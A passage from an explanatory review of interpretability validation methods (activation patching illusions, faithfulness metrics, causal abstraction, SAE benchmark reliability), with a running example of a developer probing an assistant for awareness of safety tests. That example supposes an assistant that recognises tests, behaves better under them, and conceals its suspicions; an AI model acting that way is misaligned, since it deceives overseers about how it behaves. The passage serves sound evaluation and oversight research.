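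In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part left only 20 percent of the effect, so a genuine direction would have failed the check. They also argued that a flip rate of 4.2 percent meant the search had found nothing, since their own searches in another model reached about 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own.

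The reply shows that the effect of removing the disconnected part cannot define an illusion. It explains less well why one direction outperformed its whole layer. One possible explanation is that two genuine signals in the layer normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible because they expect similar directions in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, so the same cancellation would have to occur in all of those layers.

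In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made the problem harder to dismiss by testing a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They still found an intervention in Pythia-1b that made the subject's gender strongly influence the verb, using a search only slightly more flexible than the usual one. The search had joined a direction that separates the genders to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

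A researcher might believe their second case. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a two-dimensional plane that seemed to hold the carried 1 in two-digit addition, because patching within it changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing the plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. That loss is tiny, though slightly larger than the loss from removing random planes, which left accuracy at 99.12 ± 0.13 percent. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that backup mechanisms in the model could have hidden a larger loss.

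Mapping the model's answers across the whole plane gives better evidence. Researchers moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms. Any team that finds a direction by searching for an effect can use this check to see whether unmodified activations differ along the direction that changes the output.

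### Faithfulness scores and the choice of ablation

For a circuit, the usual test of sufficiency is to ablate everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains:

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference).

The indirect-object circuit scored 87 percent for faithfulness in the original study. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with other reasonable settings and obtained scores above 100 percent and below 0. A score above 100 percent means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it prefers the wrong name.

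An ablation can be defined by six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to cut components or the connections between them, what value to substitute, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore a signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations of these choices. Cutting connections gave much higher scores than cutting whole components, and ablating at every token position lowered the scores. The version closest to the hypothesis of the circuit's discoverers, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent.

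Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first also raised the score on the real circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

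Some of this variation comes from asking different questions, not from measurement error. Miller and colleagues show this with a small compiled network in which one connection carries only information about token positions. The connection belongs in the circuit if its activation is replaced with zeros, which destroys that information, but it can be left out if the replacement is an activation from another input, which leaves the positions unchanged. Three automated methods had seemed to recover this network's circuit imperfectly because the reference circuit assumed zeros, while the methods used activations from other inputs. When the reference circuit assumed the same replacement as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

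The original 87 percent is therefore a result about one circuit under one kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the procedure exactly and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a similar problem with finding circuits, not just scoring them. Small changes in the input data or the search settings produced very different circuits, and the paper recommends that researchers routinely report stability. A team could do this by publishing the range of scores across all defensible settings and specifying in advance which setting best matches its claim.

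### Unit tests for specificity

Neither patching nor faithfulness shows whether an intervention is too broad. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a 2026 proposal, borrows the idea of unit tests from software, where programmers write small checks that a piece of code must pass. The heads in the invented example would face four:

- **Nuisance rewrites.** The effect should survive changes that do not matter, such as announcing the test in different words.
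- **Matched negatives.** The effect should disappear on prompts that look similar but lack the property, such as "this is not a test".
- **Off-target damage.** The intervention should leave unrelated abilities alone.
- **Cheap baselines at the same budget.** Ablating the heads should work better than ablating equally many heads chosen by a simple rule.

The proposal also replaces the single effect size with a curve, called a specificity frontier. Researchers vary the strength of the intervention and plot its effect on the target behaviour against the damage elsewhere. If ablating the heads removes 80 percent of the gap and lowers general accuracy by 5 points, but a crude baseline removes just as much and lowers accuracy by only 4, the heads are not a special location for test awareness.

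In a controlled case and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compact language model, failures involving particular words and negation did not show up in evidence about the target alone. This is little evidence for the protocol as a whole, but the checks are easy to run and each can rule out a common alternative explanation. They may still miss a parasite feature, because even a precise intervention can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

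### How many explanations fit one network

Even if a circuit passes every test its makers apply, a different circuit might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

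They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit, requiring the gates to be consistent with the activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and the other combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both matched the network perfectly under intervention, in a total of 159 ways.

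The count of 85 may exaggerate the disagreement, since two perfect circuits could differ by only one superfluous connection. The two algorithms conflict more clearly because their intermediate steps differ. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

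Nobody can run such a search on a language model. But the problem is not confined to XOR, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Lan and colleagues describe disagreements between published analyses of one mechanism, which also suggest that the problem arises in practice.

The comparison of algorithms in this experiment is a simple case of causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm, intervene on matching parts of the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two respond alike. Before intervening, they apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when this map can be any invertible function.

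If the map between an algorithm and a network's activations is flexible enough, any algorithm for a task can provably be matched to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all information about the input and that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some activation. Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

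In experiments on the indirect-object task, flexible maps could be trained to reach 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training data, so testing on new names is a useful check on a map that seems to fit. Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy rising roughly as the model learned the task.

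Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the proof, but it assumes that the model represents its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. This gives the assumption some support, though researchers have mostly looked with linear tools. The restriction is also not enough by itself, since the searches in *Parasite Features* used linear maps.

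### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a job-training scheme from wage records. People who enrol may differ from those who do not, so a paper has to explain what makes the comparison fair. The conditions it relies on are called identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to explain theirs too.

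Their central distinction is between validation and identification. A validation metric records what happened when researchers intervened, while identification concerns why that result supports one mechanism and not another. Patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 small had a measurable effect, but this shows that the model normally uses the direction only if the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. Each family of methods relies on its own assumptions.

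| Method | Usual evidence | What the causal claim also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes | The circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching opens no dormant one, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | Turning up a latent changes behaviour | The dictionary matches the model's own features and omits none that matter, and each latent is indivisible and stands for one concept |
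| Causal abstraction | Algorithm and network respond alike | The match holds under intervention, and the search found a real match instead of an artefact |
| Probing with ablation | Ablation changes behaviour | The concept occupies a small part of the activations, ablation removes all of it, and the behaviour depends on that concept |

Later work has challenged some of these assumptions. Lin and Liu cite a study by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Many latents in the larger SAE also split into combinations of others, so they were not indivisible.

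Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to see how often researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them partially, and four did not mention them. Five papers offered a validation metric as causal support without distinguishing the two, three did so with caveats, and two distinguished them. Those last two papers, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, studied how methods fail.

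In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Under the stricter rule, all six SAE papers did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu attribute this difference partly to the literature on patching illusions. Again, no paper had a dedicated section.

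The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single coder rated them. For the 30 papers, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. An abstract cannot contain a section on assumptions, so the score of zero out of 30 was almost inevitable. The coders also had limited agreement. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for falsifiability, 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for disclosure. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule would produce the same result. They acknowledge that the audits cannot show how common the problem is.

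Their recommendation does not depend on the counts. They want conferences to require five things of a paper that uses causal language:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the identification strategy, meaning the reasoning that connects the experiment to the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
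4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumption that patching does not activate a parallel pathway. Listing the assumption would not make it true, but it would show critics what to check. Lin and Liu complain that the circuit's discoverers never addressed the possibility of a parallel pathway, which is a little unfair, since Makelov and colleagues raised that concern later. A more general objection is that authors would paste in a standard paragraph. This is a real risk, and the fourth requirement is the best protection against it, because readers can see whether an author has run a test.

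### Formal criteria

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to define what makes an explanation valid. It treats an explanation as a readable program whose steps correspond to the network's layers. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms limit how often the program and network may disagree.

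| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's symbols after running from the start to any step, and the translated activations at that point |
| Component equivalence | The result of each single step, when it starts from the network's own translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer, after the program replaces all layers up to some point |
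| Component replaceability | The network's final answer, after the program replaces one layer |

Researchers can estimate the error rate for each axiom by counting disagreements on test inputs. If they find 20 disagreements in 1,000 inputs, the estimate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.2 to 3.1 percent.

The prefix axioms catch errors that accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 20 percent, even though every step passes a check that allows 2 percent error. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a celebrated analysis of a network that does modular addition checked the components but not their accumulated errors. They also criticise interchange intervention accuracy because it compares outputs without directly checking the intermediate states.

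They applied the axioms to that network and to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The transformer's first layer appears to split the formula into clauses, and its second appears to try out assignments of true and false. Both models are small and have exact tasks, and a readable program for a large language model is still a long way off. The axioms also don't guarantee a unique interpretation. Méloux and colleagues imposed a consistency rule on their logic gates that is close to component equivalence with no errors, and hundreds of interpretations per circuit satisfied it.

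*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests a circuit without requiring an account of what each part computes. It tests how well the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, meaning that removing any component makes it a worse match for the model. The minimality criterion penalises adding extra components, which would otherwise be an easy way to raise faithfulness. It also conflicts with completeness when a model has backup components. A backup that is idle in normal use doesn't improve the match, so a minimal circuit leaves it out, but anyone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about it.

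### When a non-unique explanation is good enough

Researchers disagree about how much uniqueness matters. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts the views of Neel Nanda and Leo Gao. Nanda judges partial explanations by their results on real models. Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient, because deeper understanding should survive changes to the model. Méloux and colleagues leave both options open. They note that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so engineers can build a bridge without deciding which is correct.

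The comparison holds only while the rival explanations are interchangeable for the user's purpose. The two XOR algorithms give the same output for every input, so either will do for predicting the network's answers. They differ in what they take the intermediate neurons to represent, so an engineer who wanted to repair an intermediate step would need to know more. A non-unique explanation is therefore adequate for some uses and unsafe for others, and researchers who propose one should say which uses they have tested.

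The developer's release decision needs only a score that tracks whether the assistant recognised a test, and several directions might provide one. The developer can refit the probe on different halves of the training prompts and at neighbouring layers, then compare the results on the 400 conversations. If every version that passes the earlier checks flags between 5 and 8 percent of them, the developer doesn't need to know which direction is the "real" one. If the versions range from 3 to 18 percent, the decision depends on an arbitrary choice among them.

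The developer might also subtract the direction from the assistant's activations during the safety test, to see how it behaves when it is unaware of the test. This works only if the direction is necessary for test awareness. If the direction only correlates with test awareness, or if a backup replaces it, the assistant will still recognise the test and its good behaviour will look more reassuring than it is. The developer should therefore try the subtraction first on announced tests where the announcement is known to change the assistant's behaviour. Subtracting the direction should make the assistant act as it does on the control prompts, while subtracting random directions of the same size should not, and answers to ordinary requests should stay the same. If the assistant still responds to the announcement, the subtraction has not hidden the test from it.

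## Checking whether a proxy tracks what it stands for

Researchers mostly use proxies to make comparisons, such as which of two SAEs is better or which of two safety tests was more convincing to a model. A proxy used this way has to rise and fall with the construct it stands for, and it can pass null tests, positive controls and causal tests without doing so reliably. The most closely audited case is SAE quality, meaning how well an SAE's latents match meaningful features of the model. Researchers have built a set of proxies for it and then tested them.

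### How researchers score an SAE

The oldest proxy is how well an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this is not the real goal. An infinitely wide SAE could have a separate latent for every activation and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, while revealing nothing about the model's structure.

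A common way of reporting reconstruction also flatters SAEs:

loss recovered = (*H*₀ − *H*\*) / (*H*₀ − *H*).

Here *H* is the model's normal error in predicting the next token, *H*\* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and *H*₀ is its error when zeros replace it. Zeros do so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent, yet using its reconstructions made GPT-4 only as good as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

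*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs. SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other SAEs. They did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, but this counts in their favour only if those metrics are sound.

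Korznikov and colleagues used three of these metrics to compare trained SAEs with partly random ones. Sparse probing fits a probe to the *k* latents whose average strength differs most between, say, French and non-French texts. In automated interpretation, a judge model uses a latent's label to predict which of 14 texts activate it. Ten of the 14 are random texts that mostly don't activate the latent, so always answering "no" would be right about 71 percent of the time. RAVEL is the causal-editing test, and its score includes a cause score, which measures whether edits change the intended fact.

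Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose that every doctor in the training biographies is male and everyone else is female. A probe for "doctor" can then succeed by detecting gender. Researchers set the *N* latents most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on balanced biographies:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data − biased accuracy).

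If these accuracies are 70, 60 and 90 percent, the ablation has closed 10 of the 30 points, and SCR is 0.33.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several professions. Researchers ablate the *N* latents that matter most to one probe and measure how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others do on average. If the doctor probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 4, TPP is 0.16. A high score suggests that the SAE stores the professions in separate latents.

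### Five properties and three tests

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, later audited its main quality metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit starts from five properties that a good proxy should have:

1. It rises with true quality wherever true quality is known.
2. It improves as an SAE trains.
3. It gives nearly the same score when someone repeats it on the same SAE with a new random seed.
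4. It separates different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
5. It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that should be interchangeable, such as the number of latents ablated.

No single group of SAEs can test all five, so Chanin scored a fixed SAE repeatedly, other SAEs at intervals during training, and a third group trained on artificial data with known features.

### How large a difference has to be

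For the first test, Chanin ran each metric five times on a public 65,000-latent SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. The table includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe more carefully.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
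| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
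| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that is unlikely to be noise. If each score has variance σ², the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. With σ known exactly, a gap would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations to be significant at the 5 percent level. But Chanin had only an estimate, *s*, from five runs. The *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for that uncertainty and replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

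minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*.

For sparse probing with one latent, the standard deviation *s* is 0.009, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.72 and another 0.74, a single run of each cannot show which is better. TPP with ten latents ablated, its standard setting, had a mean score of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so its minimum reliable difference (0.039) was larger than the mean score.

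Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier falls to about 2.3 with three runs each and 1.5 with five. The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula and would make researchers overconfident.

These thresholds cover only the noise from scoring the same SAE again. They can show that two particular SAEs differ, but a claim that one training method beats another also has to account for variation between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores over five training seeds on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one configuration, the standard deviation was 0.004 for probing with one latent across 113 tasks and 0.009 for RAVEL, compared with 0.001 for each in Chanin's repeated scoring. Comparisons of training methods should use the larger standard deviation, from the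 training seeds, in the formula.

Some researchers already interpret small gaps this cautiously. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a new SAE with the one it started from on eight probing tasks. Every difference was within 0.3 percentage points, about the size of the seed noise, and the paper does not claim a gain in interpretability.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. Sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's overall score improved with training. SCR and TPP fell when Chanin ablated 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. TPP rose on all four SAEs with ten latents ablated, the standard setting, but fell on all four with 50 or more. SCR fell on two of the four even with ten ablated, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

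A falling score doesn't prove that a metric is bad, because some real faults grow as an SAE trains. One is feature absorption, in which a general latent such as "begins with S" stops responding to certain words because more specific latents respond to them instead. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score that is high when absorption is rare. It fell from 0.892 with the smallest training budget to about 0.80 with budgets five and ten times as large. SCR might have fallen for a similar reason. To tell a bad metric from a worsening SAE, researchers need cases where they know the true features.

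### Scores against known features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset with 16,384 known features, and built matching versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Chanin measured true quality mainly by the average cosine similarity between each SAE's directions and the true features matched to them. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the SAEs agreed with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

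| Metric | Setting | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 latents | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 latents | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 ablated | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 ablated | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 ablated | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 ablated | −0.64 |

TPP was unrelated to quality at its standard setting. SCR looked respectable at ten, but it ranked Chanin's oracle, a perfect SAE built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin changed how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed, so the exact values mean little, but such instability is a poor sign in a standard benchmark.

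Sparse probing did best overall, but it saturates. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The metric could identify a poor SAE but could barely distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

Sparse probing also doesn't test the decoder, which is half of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public SAE so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. The sparse probing score barely changed (0.858 to 0.857), and the automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, SCR from 0.208 to −0.002, and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. A good probing score is therefore not enough for anyone who plans to steer a model with latents or remove them. SCR and TPP rank working SAEs badly, but they may still be useful for catching broken ones, since both fell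 sharply when the decoder was shuffled.

### Rankings of similar SAEs

Researchers usually compare close variants of one design, not SAEs as different as the four in the first training experiment. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, with three seeds for each. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Even 0.44 is modest agreement, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four gives a correlation of 0.8 with the original. On the similar SAEs, sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents produced rankings that correlated at −0.4.

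The reconstruction metrics ranked the four variants in the same order for all three seeds, so the variants did differ in some respect. This counts against the innocent explanation for inconsistent winners on other metrics, which is that the variants were about equally good and no metric should find a consistent winner. Only seven of the 34 scores separated the variants by clearly more than chance: four measures of reconstruction and dictionary use, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. SCR and TPP at their standard settings each ranked a different variant first for each seed, a result that random choice would produce more than a third of the time for either metric.

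Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and the evidence supports dropping them for ranking SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, still reports both. The TPP scores legible in its results range from 0.008 to 0.014. That spread is smaller than the minimum reliable difference on three of the four SAEs that Chanin scored repeatedly.

### Whether a good SAE is a useful one

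The metrics so far compare SAEs with one another. Someone deciding whether to use an SAE at all has to compare it with simpler tools for the same job.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison for probing. They collected 113 classification datasets, from front-page headlines to logical entailment, and fitted probes to SAE latents and, using logistic regression and four other methods, directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have favoured SAEs unfairly, so they selected methods by validation score instead. For each dataset, they picked the best of the five direct methods, then the best from a list that also included SAE probes, and compared the test scores of the two choices.

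With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or one class was rare, but found no meaningful gain there either. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes, both on mislabelled data and on eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language.

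sae-probes comes from this study, so the most reliable metric for ranking SAEs is based on a task at which they lose to logistic regression. The metric can still rank SAEs accurately against each other, but a rising score is not evidence that they have become worth using.

Two other results from 2025 were also negative. *AxBench* (2025) tests steering, in which researchers try to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. SAEs did worse on it than simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had disappointed on practical tasks and that it was giving SAE research lower priority. According to Chanin's summary, the team's results on a safety-relevant probing task agreed with both of the other studies.

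Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reverse the finding on steering. They suspected that the SAE latents in *AxBench* had poor labels, so they matched latents to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches after filtering. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all. Steering then came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a light form of retraining, but still scored below prompting.

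The comparison is uneven because the LoRA score came from the original, harder concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many machine-written labels. The procedure also starts with latents that match some tag well, while a user usually starts with a concept and hopes that a latent for it exists. Jørgensen and Hansen still show that part of the earlier failure came from bad labels and bad tuning, not from the latents themselves.

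The 2025 conclusion about probing has held up better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when they pooled information across all of a text's tokens. The advantage shrank once Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes pool too. The survey argues that positive and negative findings on SAE classification need not conflict, because the studies differ in what they pool, which latents they select and what they compare against.

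Usefulness is itself an imperfect proxy for SAE quality. Every task in these studies starts with a concept that someone has already named and labelled, which gives supervised methods an obvious advantage. SAEs may still help find concepts that nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether SAEs help on other tasks, but a team relying on that possibility should also compare SAEs with a simple alternative on those tasks.

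### One ranking, two labels

Another check for any score that ranks cases is to calculate the AUROC twice on the same ranking, once against the proxy label and once against the best available label for the construct. In this invented example, a test-awareness probe ranks six conversations.

| Rank by probe score | Came from a test (proxy) | Assistant believed it was a test (construct) |
|---|---|---|
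| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes |

The probe's AUROC against the proxy is 1, because every "yes" ranks above every "no". Its AUROC against the construct is 4/9, or 0.44, which is slightly worse than chance, because the "yes" ranks higher in four of the nine pairs of one "yes" and one "no".

Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, found nearly as wide a gap in practice, though for scores computed from text, not activations. Their score measured how much the first 50 characters of two models' replies differed, and was meant to identify prompts that one model refused and the other answered. The proxy label recorded whether exactly one of the two openings contained a refusal phrase. On the refusal benchmark XSTest, the score had an AUROC of 0.985 against the proxy label, but only 0.592 against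 a judge model's reading of the complete replies.

The models' stock openings explain much of the gap. When asked about the best way to steal a car, one model began by describing its thinking process and the other began by declining, but both refused. Eleven of the 13 pairs the proxy flagged were like this. The score and the proxy agreed because both depended on the same stock phrases.

The 0.592 figure is itself unreliable, because on a sample that people also checked, the judge found disagreement between the models on 15.6 percent of prompts and the people found it on only 2.8 percent. Weon and Kang therefore rely more on an experiment with 2,000 questions that have known answers. With 50 characters of text, the score's AUROC was 0.697 against a proxy that searched for the answer's wording and 0.513 against correctness. When the score and proxy could both use at least 120 characters, the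 gap fell from 0.184 to at most 0.045.

They also applied the proxy rule only to the text after the first 50 characters, which the score had not used. The AUROC was still 0.634, so the openings predicted something about the later wording, but not whether the answers were right. A team that had checked only the proxy would have found the 50-character version the most convincing. Researchers seem to check rarely whether a proxy tracks what it stands for. In a sample of 38 papers on choosing which model should handle a query, Weon and Kang found three that had compared their label with what it stood for.

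Devbunova's first probe had a similar weakness, since its labels and its scores could both depend on layout. A probe on the last token before the reply can draw on everything in the prompt, so an independent label has to come from outside the prompt, such as from the assistant's answer in a separate run.

### Applying the checks to another proxy

The same checks work for most proxies:

1. Write down the construct, the proxy, and the evidence used to produce each label and score.
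2. Score the same object at least five times and multiply the standard deviation by 3.93. Ignore smaller gaps between single runs. For a claim about a training method, repeat the training as well.
3. Change settings that should not matter and see whether the ranking survives.
4. Build cases whose order is known, including a perfect one and some deliberately broken ones. Check that the proxy orders them correctly and still has room to rise.
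5. Label some cases for the construct, using different evidence from the proxy's, and score one ranking against both labels.
6. Compare the proxy with the simplest method that could do the same job, with the same data and equal care in tuning.

For the developer's test-awareness probe, the fifth step exposes a gap in the claim sheet. The sheet's validity gate keeps only prompts that the assistant classified correctly in a separate run. The proxy label and the construct label are identical for those prompts, so only the excluded prompts can show which label the probe follows. Suppose the assistant mistook 60 of the 300 new tests for ordinary conversations. A probe for test awareness should score those 60 low, while a probe for the style of safety tests should score them as high as the rest. For the sixth step, the developer could train a classifier on the conversation text alone. If it predicts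 the assistant's answers as well as the probe does, the probe adds nothing to what people could learn by reading the prompts.

Where no ground truth exists, some doubt will remain after all six steps. Chanin could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL against known features, because artificial features have no names or associated facts. Sparse probing passed, but on artificial data that assume concepts are directions. If a real model stores some concepts in another form, SAEs could miss them while their scores stayed repeatable and kept improving with training. The labels for the construct can also be wrong. If an assistant concealed its suspicions, some of those 60 tests would end up in the wrong group, and a probe that correctly detected the suspicion would appear to have failed.

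## Reporting one number or several

The developer in the running example now has three measures of test awareness: the probe's score for each conversation, the assistant's answer to a question about that conversation in a separate run, and the mentions of a test that sometimes appear in the assistant's written reasoning. These measures may well disagree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* treats a model's representations, its statements and its response to steering as distinct facets of evaluation awareness, because measuring them gave different information. The developer could report the measures separately or merge them into a composite, a single score that a fixed rule computes from several proxies.

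A single score suits a release decision because a yes-or-no decision needs a threshold on something. It also makes two versions of a model easy to compare. If the developer fixes the score in advance, nobody can look at several results afterwards and report the one that favours release. Composite scores are widespread in health care. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* (McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 325 papers that developed them, and cites research suggesting that people who weigh too many factors take mental shortcuts that may not serve them well.

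McDonnell and colleagues also warn that a composite can hide a serious failing, which is the main argument for reporting several numbers. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rules out summary scores for this reason. A circuit with strong causal evidence from a single model could get the same score as one with moderate evidence from two model families, and a reader would want to know which was which. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* points out that different failings also need different remedies. A vague construct needs a clearer definition, while a finding from one set of prompts needs replication. Barez and colleagues likewise give separate metrics for completeness, stability and causal validity.

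Which argument is stronger depends on how the proxies relate to one another, and researchers can measure that.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

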